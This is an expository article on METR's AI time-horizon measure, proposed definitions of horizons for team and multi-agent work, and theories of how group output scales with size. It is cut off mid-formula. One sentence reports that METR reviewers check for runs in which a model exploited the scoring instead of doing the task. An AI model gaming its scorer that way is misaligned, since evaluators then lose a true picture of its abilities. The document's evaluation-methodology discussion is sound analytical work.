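# Measuring the time horizon of group work, and how team output scales with size

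## How time horizons are measured, and why group work does not fit

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person working alone needs to finish them. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, developed the measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gave the first full account of it.

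METR's definition assumes one person, but groups carry out most projects that last months. Extending it to groups requires deciding which human time to count when several people share the work. That decision depends on how a team's output changes with its size, since ten people rarely finish a project in a tenth of the time one person would need. The same problem arises for teams of AI agents, in which several copies of a model, or several different models, divide a task.

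### From timed attempts to a horizon

To measure time horizons, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. The 170 tasks in the 2025 suite take people from one second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script, while an eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies. For these tasks, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

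When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, multiplying all n times together and taking the nth root. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because human times tend to differ by factors rather than by fixed amounts, and because it predicts AI success better.

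Failed attempts do not enter the calculation. Many people failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty: they lacked the particular expertise, got bored, or gave up early because the payment scheme made it worthwhile to move on. Leaving these attempts out makes long tasks look shorter than they are, since fewer than half of the people succeeded on many of them. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47% but changes their doubling time by less than 10% in every variation.

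METR then tests AI models, running each with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its exchanges with the working environment. According to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR now launches six independent runs on each task, about 1,000 in all. A program scores each result. If the score is on a scale, METR converts it to success or failure using a threshold based on human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

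The last step is to fit a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For each AI system, METR estimates the 50% horizon, h, and the slope, β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the probability of success is σ(0), or one half. The slope determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble many others in the suite.

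For example, OpenAI's model o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in the 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, o3's 80% horizon is 22 minutes. Since σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is about 1.386, the slope is 1.386 divided by ln(5), or 0.86. For an eight-hour task, ln(110/480) is −1.47. Multiplying this by the slope gives −1.27, so the predicted success rate is 22%. For a one-hour task, it is 63%.

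This slope is calculated from the reported ratio and is not METR's fitted value for o3, but the result does not depend much on it. Ratios of four and six give 19% and 24% for the eight-hour task. The formula leaves the base of the logarithm open, and switching to base 2 changes the slope from 0.86 to 0.60 but leaves every predicted probability the same. Readers therefore need to know the base to interpret a slope, but not to interpret a horizon.

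Time horizons need careful interpretation even for solo work. A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a system may always succeed at some and always fail at others. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 80% horizon is read from the same curve as the 50% horizon. One of the 2025 paper's main authors explains in a later METR note that this curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on very hard tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon.

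Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In the new fit, difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who says that a team of agents has "doubled the horizon" of a single agent should also give the horizon it started from.

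### Serial human labour

The note for METR describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI system can replace half the time. Serial means that one person does the steps one after another. The horizon is often misread as the time that an AI system can run unattended, but the AI's running time is not in the formula, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

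(The phrase "effective horizon length" in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines refers to something else: roughly, how much data a model must process in training before it is clear whether a small change has improved it. That quantity helps to estimate how much training data and computation a future system would need, and says nothing directly about how long a task a finished system can complete.)

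Because METR emphasizes serial work, it requires a task to be a coherent unit that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. It therefore counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The same rule applies to searching a ten-million-word text for a few scattered facts, because many people, or many simultaneous calls to a model, could each search a portion. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

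Without such a rule the measure would be worthless, since anyone could produce a 1,000-hour task by joining short ones together. But the rule settles only the extreme cases, which are collections of unrelated problems and single unbroken chains of reasoning. A large software project falls between them, because a team can split it, with effort, into parts that depend on one another. METR's definition depends mostly on the word "trivially", and it gives no length for such work.

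### The readings and their ceiling

This gap mattered little while horizons were short. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's 50% time horizons as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. They count a working month as 167 hours, which is fewer than four doublings from 12 hours.

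The recent figures are much less certain than the earlier ones. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and says she does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones. To put an upper bound on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the suite's hardest tasks.

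METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, to its chart on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite then in use (Time Horizon 1.1). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon on that chart as four hours. If the 50% horizon is still four to six times the 80% horizon, as in the 2025 paper, it would be 16 to 24 hours, a range that begins at METR's 16-hour threshold.

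The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. In the 2025 suite, 21 tasks had only researchers' estimates, and the note for METR reports that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. Random errors in these estimates tend to cancel out, but a systematic error would not. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Measuring projects that take months would require relying on such estimates even more.

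On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models on work relevant to AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks, and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks should raise the 16-hour ceiling, but they do not settle what "length" means when a group would normally do the work.

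Data from real workplaces suggest shorter time horizons than the benchmark does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks requiring two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%. After adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Naam estimates the 80% horizon there at 16 minutes and the equivalent at Google at nine minutes. He concludes that the benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

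Part of that gap arises because METR's human testers are new to each task. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt a few real repairs to METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer an hour, and so counts as an hour on METR's scale, may take a specialist only a few minutes. Naam acknowledges that this could explain a difference of up to tenfold, but he finds discrepancies of over 30-fold. The size of the remaining gap is debatable because his estimates rest on his own adjustments, but its direction is harder to dispute, since METR itself finds that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

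### When more than one person does the work

No task in the 2025 suite involves interacting with other autonomous agents. Kwa and colleagues list this as one way the suite differs from real work, and they expect that having to coordinate or compete would make tasks harder. The tasks are self-contained and require no back-and-forth with a colleague or manager. Lee observes that tasks in real workplaces are often connected to other tasks, and that goals may change as people work on them.

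A three-year time horizon could mean that an AI system can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do that person's job with no feedback at all. According to the note for METR, there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks with repeated human interaction that could distinguish the two.

The method could be applied to a group of AI agents. METR could run a team of agents in the scaffold and record success or failure as before, though the team would get a longer horizon only by succeeding at harder tasks, not by finishing sooner. The difficulty is in measuring how long the tasks take humans. If a project needs, say, a chip designer, a statistician and a lawyer, there may be nobody who could finish it alone, and so no successful solo times to average. METR could time whole teams instead, at far greater expense, but it would then have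 to choose among several quantities that are identical, or nearly so, when one person does everything.

Suppose a skilled engineer working alone needs 40 working hours to build a piece of software (its solo time), and a well-staffed team of four needs 16 working hours from start to finish (its team time). If all four work throughout, the project uses 64 person-hours, the total working hours of all members. The speed-up is the solo time divided by the team time, here 2.5. The efficiency is the speed-up divided by the number of members, here 0.625. The extra 24 person-hours went on things the lone engineer never had to do, such as explaining decisions to colleagues, waiting for their parts and fixing whatever did not fit together.

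| Quantity | Software project, 4 people | 1,000 one-hour problems, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Solo time | 40 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Team time | 16 hours | 1 hour |
| Person-hours | 64 | 1,000 |
| Speed-up | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| Efficiency | 0.625 | 1 |

The column on the right shows the effect of METR's rule on divisible work. METR defines the horizon in terms of solo time, but in effect it uses team time when it calls the 1,000 problems a one-hour task. For a task that nobody can divide, solo time and team time are the same. The software project can be partly divided, and its length is 16, 40 or 64 hours depending on which quantity one picks. The proposed definitions of a group horizon differ in this choice. The difference between 16 and 64 hours is two doublings, or about 14 months of AI progress at the rate that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025.

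## Proposed definitions of a horizon for group work

In an invented example, one skilled engineer could finish a software project alone in 1,000 working hours, or about six months. A team of eight could finish it in 200 hours, and a larger team would be no faster. The team's speed-up is therefore five, and because the eight use 1,600 person-hours, their efficiency is 62.5%. A succession of people could also finish the project if each worked on it for 40 hours and then left for good, but not if each had less time.

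Each of these figures could serve as the length of the project. An AI system that completes half of projects like this one would have a horizon of 1,000 hours by one definition and 40 hours by another.

### Solo time and person-hours

METR uses solo time, so it would put the project at 1,000 hours. This figure does not depend on how well anyone runs a team, but it does depend on METR's rule against divisible tasks. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, whose author draws on experience at METR, notes that many of the long tasks that satisfy this rule need specialized knowledge, for example of cryptography or machine learning, which may be a side effect of the rule. Because of the rule, METR's suite favors work that is hard to divide, so a horizon measured on it may be a poor guide to large projects that divide well.

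Companies budget in person-hours, and by that measure the project is 1,600 hours long. But the total rises when a team is wasteful. If sixteen people worked on the project, it would still take 200 hours, and the total would double to 3,200 person-hours. An AI system that produced the same software would then have twice the horizon, only because somebody overstaffed the human team.

The same problem arises when researchers count the steps AI agents take. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realizes. The realized horizon includes the number of agents taking part. Repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into an eighty-operation one. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) deals with this by defining a task's "intrinsic horizon" as the smallest number of effective actions an optimal agent would need.

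The equivalent for people would be the fewest person-hours that could complete the project. Here that is the lone engineer's 1,000 hours, so the corrected measure equals solo time whenever one person has all the necessary skills. It also doesn't account for divisible work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* lengthens some of its tasks by combining independent ones, and even an optimal agent must then carry out the actions for every one.

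The same number of agent-hours can also produce different results. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), single AI agents that worked on a graph classification problem for 12 hours scored 52.7 on average, while teams of two that worked for six hours, also a total of 12 agent-hours, scored 57.4. Most of the gain came from having a second attempt, since the better of two agents working independently for six hours scored 57.6. There were only ten team runs, but they are enough to show that total hours leave out something important about how the work was arranged.

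### Groups of a fixed size

In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a definition that keeps group size and working time separate. He calls a system a "t-AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts who are given time t on most cognitive tasks. To describe systems that surpass any individual, he extends this to a "(t,n)-AGI", which beats any group of n people working together for time t.

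For the invented project, the relevant standard is (200 hours, 8). Outperforming the eight engineers would count towards it, but the system would also have to outperform other groups of eight on other kinds of work. Ngo's standard is much harder to meet than METR's, which requires a 50% success rate on one set of tasks. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research. If that gap persisted, a system with a 1,000-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only 10 to 25 hours in visual computer use.

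Using two numbers, group size and time per person, avoids treating all person-hours as interchangeable. Eight people with 200 hours each and 1,600 people with one hour each both have 1,600 person-hours, but people in the larger group would barely have time to read the specification. However, a system then no longer has a single horizon. It has one for each group size, which is the longest time at which it still beats the group, so plotting progress requires choosing a group size first.

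Ngo also leaves open how many copies of the AI system may run, and for how long. He suggests a principled version might specify a fraction of the world's computing power, but he expects this will rarely matter, because the main question is usually whether the system can do the task at all. That assumption is less safe for teams of agents, since a second attempt alone can raise the score.

### Team time

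In March 2026, Cotra reported that her METR colleague Tom Cunningham had suggested that the calendar time a large team needs might reflect a task's intrinsic difficulty better than the time one person needs. By this measure, the invented project is 200 working hours long, or five 40-hour weeks.

Team time needs no rule against trivial division, because work that splits easily already gets a short length. Work that a team can only partly divide gets an intermediate length.

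However, the proposal requires a definition of a well-staffed team. A column in Communications of the ACM (2019) compares published models of software costs and finds that in all of them a manager can shorten a project by spending more, but only down to a limit. The limit and the cost of reaching it differ between models. If every project has such a limit, team time can be defined as the shortest schedule that any team could achieve. The column adds that achieving it takes good management as well as money, so a measured team time will partly reflect the quality of the managers.

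Cotra says that solo time and team time have been very similar for METR's tasks so far, because the tasks take from one second to perhaps 20 hours. The historical trend therefore cannot show which of the two an AI system's ability follows.

### Short stints and handovers

The last definition came out of a disagreement about very long horizons. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) considered software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, if their budget was about what a human would cost. That was around 20 times their horizon on METR's suite.

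A commenter replied that a more relevant notion of length was the smallest T for which an unlimited supply of people could finish the task if each worked on it for only T hours. This is the decomposed horizon, and it is 40 hours for the invented project.

The commenter's main example was rewriting an existing program when a full set of tests is available. A newcomer can pick one failing test, look at how the original program behaves, write the missing piece and run the other tests to check that nothing broke, all without knowing much about the whole program. The commenter thought that people with a few days each could finish such projects, so the real horizon was probably a few days or a week. These people would also make many mistakes in anything the tests did not cover and leave code that is hard to maintain, which is roughly how AI systems fail at these tasks.

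Greenblatt broadly agreed, but he limited the successive workers' labor to about 100 times the hours the task would normally take. Without a limit, a process would qualify even if each worker contributed almost nothing.

To see the effect of this cap, suppose that every newcomer to the invented project needs r hours to catch up and then works at the lone engineer's pace. In a stint of T hours, T − r are productive, so the project takes T / (T − r) times its normal labor. If 40 hours is the shortest stint that satisfies the 100-fold cap, r must be 39.6 hours. Each person then contributes 24 minutes of new work, and the project takes 2,500 people and 100,000 hours of labor.

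With a cap of ten times normal labor, the shortest stint is 44 hours, and with a cap of two it is 79 hours. The exact cap thus matters less than one might expect. Once it is generous, the decomposed horizon is close to the time it takes to catch up. (The model assumes that catching up takes equally long throughout. In a real project it could take longer as the code grows.)

This dependence on catching up is also a weakness. Greenblatt notes that AI systems are already extremely good, compared with people, at absorbing a complicated situation from a clear written account. They may soon be especially good at leaving notes for one another too. Human handovers would then be a poor guide to how much an AI team loses by dividing its work. He also warns that AI systems with a decomposed horizon of one week could speed up AI research far more than systems with a solo horizon of one week, so readers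 would have to relearn how to interpret the numbers. He proposes instead to keep solo time and report a separate horizon for each kind of task.

| Definition | What it holds fixed | The invented project | 1,000 one-hour problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo time | One worker | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours (1 under METR's rule) |
| Person-hours | Total labor | 1,600 hours | 1,000 hours |
| (t,n)-AGI | Group size and working time | One item in the (200 hours, 8) test | One item in the (1 hour, 1,000) test |
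| Team time | A well-staffed team | 200 hours | 1 hour |
| Decomposed horizon | Longest stint per person, with a cap on labor | 40 hours | 1 hour |

The project's length ranges from 40 to 1,600 hours, a difference of a little over five doublings, or about three years of progress at the 2019–2025 rate.

### How far long projects divide

These differences matter because long projects, Cotra argues, are easier to divide than short ones. A typical one-hour task is debugging a failing test. It would go badly if one person wrote a print statement and another read the error message, because each step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognizable parts, but they depend on each other in ways that emerge during the work, as when the game logic turns out to need something from the graphics. One person working for a day is probably still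 the fastest way to do it.

A team can, however, divide up a month of work. For an online shop, the team can write a design document, and one member can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory system. Projects of several person-years nearly always can and should be split up this way. Cotra suspects that many big software projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks each, much as a school test with 100 questions is 100 thirty-second tasks. She allows for exceptions, such as a mathematician who spends a year on a single conjecture.

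If an extreme version of this were true, an AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Some copies would divide the work as managers, others would do the pieces, and with good records, no copy would need to understand the whole project.

Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a project is itself hard. People on well-organized projects still benefit from a sense of the bigger picture that their task lists do not capture. She guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that sense might be a two-month task.

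Cotra's guess happens to fit the invented project, which takes one person six months. The plan would take two months, or about 330 hours, so a system with an 80-hour horizon could do all the pieces but not produce the plan. The project would therefore require a horizon of 330 hours if divided, instead of 1,000. At the 2019–2025 rate, division would bring it within reach about 11 months earlier, which is a large but limited gain. The gain would be greater if planning could also be divided. Cotra thinks the approach might work surprisingly well for many software projects, because AI agents are cheap and can keep at tedious work, so they could write far more documentation than any human team would.

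Ngo made a similar claim three years earlier. He wrote that a one-year AGI would have to beat people at basically everything, because projects that take much longer almost always break down into subtasks that do not require the full context. He gave the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a longer project, and conceded that the full context often helps.

People disagree over how small the pieces can get. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog tentatively guessed that most tasks could be split into eight-hour pieces. Cotra's pieces last a few weeks, and Ngo's claim only requires pieces of up to a year, about 250 times as long as the reader's. None of them tested these figures. Epoch AI, a research organization, says real tasks tend to be bundled together and hard to separate, which is a reason to doubt the smallest figures. It considers this bundling one of several reasons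 why so much work remains unautomated even where the individual tasks take an hour or less.

### Whether solo horizons will grow faster than exponentially

Cotra draws a forecast from Cunningham's proposal. She writes that if team time is the better measure of difficulty, solo horizons should begin to grow faster than exponentially "about now". Each doubling would then take less time than the one before.

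To test this, let S be a task's solo time and T its team time, and suppose that they are related by

T = c × S^a

where c and a are constants and a is below 1. Longer projects then gain more from having a team. Solving for S gives

S = (T / c)^(1/a)

If an AI system's horizon in team time doubles every D months, its horizon in solo time grows by a factor of 2^(1/a) over the same period, so it doubles every a × D months. For example, if D is seven and a is 0.5, the horizon in solo time doubles every three and a half months, twice as fast as the horizon in team time. As long as a is fixed, the greater divisibility of long projects makes growth faster, but it remains exponential with a constant doubling time.

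Growth is faster than exponential only if *a* falls as projects get longer. The table below shows the difference for a system that starts with a horizon of 20 hours and doubles its team-time horizon every seven months. In the last column, *a* is 1 for the first doubling, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

| Month | Team-time horizon | Solo horizon, a = 0.5 | Solo horizon, a falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
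| 7 | 40 hours | 80 hours | 40 hours |
| 14 | 80 hours | 320 hours | 160 hours |
| 21 | 160 hours | 1,280 hours | 1,280 hours |
| 28 | 320 hours | 5,120 hours | 20,480 hours |

Cotra's forecast is sound for the near future. If solo time and team time are about equal up to 20 hours, a is close to 1 for those tasks, and it must drop once teams begin finishing projects sooner than individuals. In the invented project, team time rises from 20 to 200 hours while solo time rises from 20 to 1,000. Over that range, a averages ln(10) / ln(50), or 0.59, which shortens a seven-month doubling time to about four months. A system with a 20-hour horizon would reach the project in 23 months instead of 40.

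After that drop, the argument does not guarantee further acceleration. Her examples suggest that work keeps getting more divisible as it grows from months to years, but they are impressions. Only records of real projects could supply values of a.

Team sizes are one check on how far a could fall. At month 28, the speed-up implied by the table is 16 if a stays at 0.5 and 64 if it keeps falling. At the invented project's efficiency of 62.5%, these speed-ups would take teams of 26 and 102 people. For a to keep falling, teams would have to get much larger without becoming much less efficient. In the limiting case, a reaches zero and team time stops rising with project size. A system whose team-time horizon passed that ceiling could do projects of any length, which is the extreme version of Cotra's argument.

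The derivation also assumes that team-time horizons double at a steady rate, which nobody has shown. If solo horizons double steadily instead, team-time horizons will grow more slowly as tasks get longer, with a doubling time of D / a months, or 14 months in the example above. The trend so far fits either possibility.

Greenblatt has another reason to expect acceleration, which does not depend on teams. A system that can notice its mistakes and recover from them could in principle keep going forever, so beyond some point each doubling of its horizon should be easier than the last. He believes this has already begun for software tasks that are easy to check.

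Whether recovery has this effect depends on how the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk per hour is constant, the chance of success keeps falling as tasks get longer, and the horizon is finite. An infinite 50% horizon requires the risk per hour to fall so quickly that the chance of success never drops below one half. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* reports that the failure rate of AI agents does fall during a task, which favors Greenblatt's view, but gives no evidence that it falls fast enough. His evidence is mainly impressive demonstrations and a larger gap between types of task than he had expected. This supports a long horizon on easily checked work better than it supports a particular growth curve, especially since his estimate ranges from one month to several years.

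METR's suite cannot settle the matter either. Cotra guessed in March that horizons on the kind of software task METR uses would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure them. In the table, the two solo columns are already far apart at month 14, at 160 and 320 hours, but both values are at least ten times the length at which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

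## Theories of how output changes with group size

How far team time falls below solo time depends on what a group gains from each new member. Theories from computer science, software engineering, psychology and economics differ on this for large groups. In some, output keeps rising as the group grows, though more slowly, while in others it levels off or falls.

### The longest chain of steps

The simplest theory needs two numbers. One is the total work, W, which equals the solo time. The other is the critical path, D, which is the longest chain of steps that people must take one after another. A group of n people cannot do better than divide the work equally, so it needs at least W/n hours. It also needs at least D hours, because extra people do nothing to shorten the chain. The group's time, T, is therefore at least the larger of the two:

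T ≥ max(W/n, D)

There is also an upper limit. Notes from NYU give the theorem for computer processors: if none of them sits idle while a step is ready to start, then

T ≤ W/n + D

A group that keeps everyone busy takes at most twice the lower limit on completion time. In practice there is always some overhead because handing out a task takes time, according to notes from Princeton.

In the invented software project, W is 1,000 hours. If the critical path is what limits larger teams' speed, D is 200 hours, and the greatest possible speed-up is W/D, or five. Five people could reach it only if they never had to wait for one another. The theorem guarantees only that five people would finish within 400 hours, and eight people within 325 hours.

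The theory also gives team time a clearer meaning. If coordination takes no time or effort, the shortest schedule any team could achieve is D. The exponent a, which relates team time to solo time, then describes how fast critical paths lengthen as projects grow.

The lower limit is arithmetic, so no observation could refute it. The upper limit, however, assumes that the steps are fixed in advance, that any member can do any step equally well, and that coordination takes no time. If a group keeps everyone busy and still takes longer than W/n + D, at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

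Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, used a similar argument against building computers out of many processors. Amdahl (1967) estimated that about 40% of the instructions computers executed managed data, and that these had to run in sequence. He thought a specialized machine might halve that share, but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. Throughput could therefore rise only five- to sevenfold, however many processors the machine had.

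His paper contains no formula. The equation now known as Amdahl's law came later, and Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, writes it as

speed-up = n / (1 + σ(n − 1))

where σ is the fraction of the work that only one processor can do at a time. As n grows, the speed-up approaches 1/σ. If σ is 0.2, for example, the speed-up can never exceed five.

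That is the same ceiling as in the invented project, but Amdahl's law assumes that everyone else waits while one member does the sequential part, whereas a critical path can run alongside other work. With σ at 0.2, eight people would therefore need 300 hours, and no team, however large, could get down to 200. If eight people finish in exactly 200 hours, that is evidence against Amdahl's law and for the critical-path theory.

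Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors take on bigger problems. If the sequential part stays fixed while the rest grows with the number of processors, n processors do σ + (1 − σ)n times as much work as one in the same time. With σ at 0.05, 20 processors do about 19 times as much work as one in the same time, but they finish a fixed job only about ten times as fast.

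Both formulas are correct, but they apply to different cases. Amdahl's applies to team time, because the job is fixed. Gustafson's premise matters for Cotra's claim that long projects divide better than short ones, which requires the sequential part to grow more slowly than the project. Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, caution that truly linear gains have been extremely difficult to achieve, even with computers.

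### The cost of coordination

In the theories described so far, an extra member could be useless but never harmful. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Those who already know the project have to spend time training the newcomers, and somebody has to divide the work again. Everyone also has more colleagues to keep informed. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five people have 10 links and ten people have 45.

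Suppose five engineers have 400 person-hours of work left, which would take them 80 hours. Five more people join. Each newcomer spends the first 40 hours learning from one of the original engineers, so nobody makes progress on the project during that time. The ten of them then need another 40 hours, so they finish at hour 80, when the original five would have finished alone. Any time they spend dividing up the work again or maintaining the 35 extra links between people makes the project later.

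With 800 person-hours left, the same five newcomers would cut the remaining time from 160 hours to 120, not counting those other costs. Brooks's argument is therefore strongest near the end of a project, and researchers testing it need to record when people joined as well as how many.

Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, combined Amdahl's waiting with a cost for every pair. His Universal Scalability Law, in the notation that Holtman and Gunther use, is

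C(n) = n / (1 + α(n − 1) + βn(n − 1))

C(n) is the output of n members divided by the output of one, which for a fixed job equals the speed-up. The parameter α measures time lost queueing for something members share, and β measures time spent keeping every member's information consistent with everyone else's. If β is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. The denominator is the number of person-hours the group uses for each hour one member would need alone.

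The table below uses α = 0.05 and β = 0.001.

| Members | Pairs | Speed-up with β = 0 (Amdahl) | Speed-up with β = 0.001 (Gunther) | Efficiency (Gunther) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 82% |
| 20 | 190 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 43% |
| 31 | 465 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 29% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 16.8 | 6.3 | 6% |

The loss from interactions between pairs of members barely affects a group of five, but it is the largest loss in a group of 100, which produces slightly less than a group of ten. Output peaks at the square root of (1 − α)/β, which here is about 31 members. Growing from 20 to 31 members adds less than half of one person's output in total.

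This makes a "well-staffed" team harder to define, because a team of 31 is the fastest, but a team of 20 is 95% as fast with about two-thirds of the people. If α and β are the same for every project, the best possible speed-up is always about nine, so team time would rise in proportion to solo time and the exponent a would be 1. For long projects to divide better, as Cotra suggests, α or β has to fall as projects grow.

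Gunther shows that the law describes a particular kind of queue, in which machines break down and wait for a single repairer. In an office version, each engineer works alone for 38 hours and then needs two hours with the manager. The manager's share of that 40-hour cycle is α, or 0.05. Each meeting also lengthens by 2.4 minutes for each other person in the queue, which gives a β of 0.001. With 31 engineers, each meeting lasts 3.2 hours and the whole queue takes 99 hours. With 100, each meeting lasts nearly six hours, and the queue takes 596 hours for every 38 hours that each engineer works alone.

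The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the engineers need the manager at once. Staggering the meetings would raise output. A hierarchy would also help, unless everyone has to stay consistent with everyone else, because fewer pairs of people would have to coordinate. If 100 people form ten groups of ten, and only the group leaders talk across groups, there are 495 links instead of 4,950.

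The evidence for Gunther's law comes mainly from computers. Holtman and Gunther fitted it to measurements of WebSphere, IBM's software for running web applications, and obtained an α of 0.18 and a β of 0.00047. With these values, capacity peaks at about 42 simultaneous users, at 4.5 times the capacity measured for one. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) applies the same curve to groups of robots. For people, Gunther offers only an analogy between the pairwise term and Brooks's argument.

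A curve with two adjustable parameters can fit many sets of measurements that rise and then fall, so a good fit is weak evidence about the cause. A better test would estimate α and β from small groups and then predict the size at which output peaks. The law would also fail if n members working together produced more than n times as much as one member alone, because neither parameter can be negative.

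### Different kinds of task

Gunther's formula treats output as a quantity to which every member contributes. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner argued that what a group can achieve depends on how its task combines individual efforts. In additive tasks, such as shoveling snow, the result is the sum of what everyone does. In disjunctive tasks, such as solving a riddle, the group can do as well as its best member. In conjunctive tasks, such as climbing a mountain roped together, the group can do only as well as its weakest member.

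Adding people helps when a task needs only one member to succeed and hurts when it needs every member to succeed, even if coordination takes no time. Suppose each member independently has a 50% chance of success. A group of five then succeeds 97% of the time if one success is enough, but only 3% of the time if all five must succeed.

The benefit of having more people to choose from also fades quickly. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of five people is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9, and the best of 100 about 2.5. The weakest member is below the mean by the same amounts. By contrast, the potential output of an additive task doubles when the group doubles in size.

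Steiner's limits describe a group's potential, and he expected real groups to lose some of it through poor coordination and lower motivation. A disjunctive task also requires the group to recognize the right answer when a member finds it. This is easy when the answer is a program that can be checked with tests, but harder when it is a research plan. A group that picks among its members' answers at random does no better than an average member.

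Large projects usually combine these types of task. In software, writing features is mostly additive, finding the cause of a bug is disjunctive, and keeping the program running can be conjunctive, since one faulty component may crash the rest. A single scaling curve for software therefore averages over parts that scale differently.

Group members sometimes build on each other's work rather than just choose among complete answers. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) cites the discovery of the structure of DNA, in which Watson and Crick built on Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data. If a group solves a problem that none of its members could solve alone, it exceeds the best-member limit, so the task was not purely disjunctive.

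### Members who make the same mistakes

The 97% figure holds only if the five attempts are independent, and attempts by copies of the same AI model often aren't. GPT-5, for instance, always solved about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and never solved another third. If it has a 50% chance on each of the rest, a single run succeeds half the time on average. But five runs would produce at least one success on only 66% of the tasks, and more runs could not raise that above 67%.

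When a group averages its members' estimates, there is an exact formula for the loss. Suppose that n people each estimate the length of a project, that their errors all have the same variance, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. The effective number of independent estimates is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

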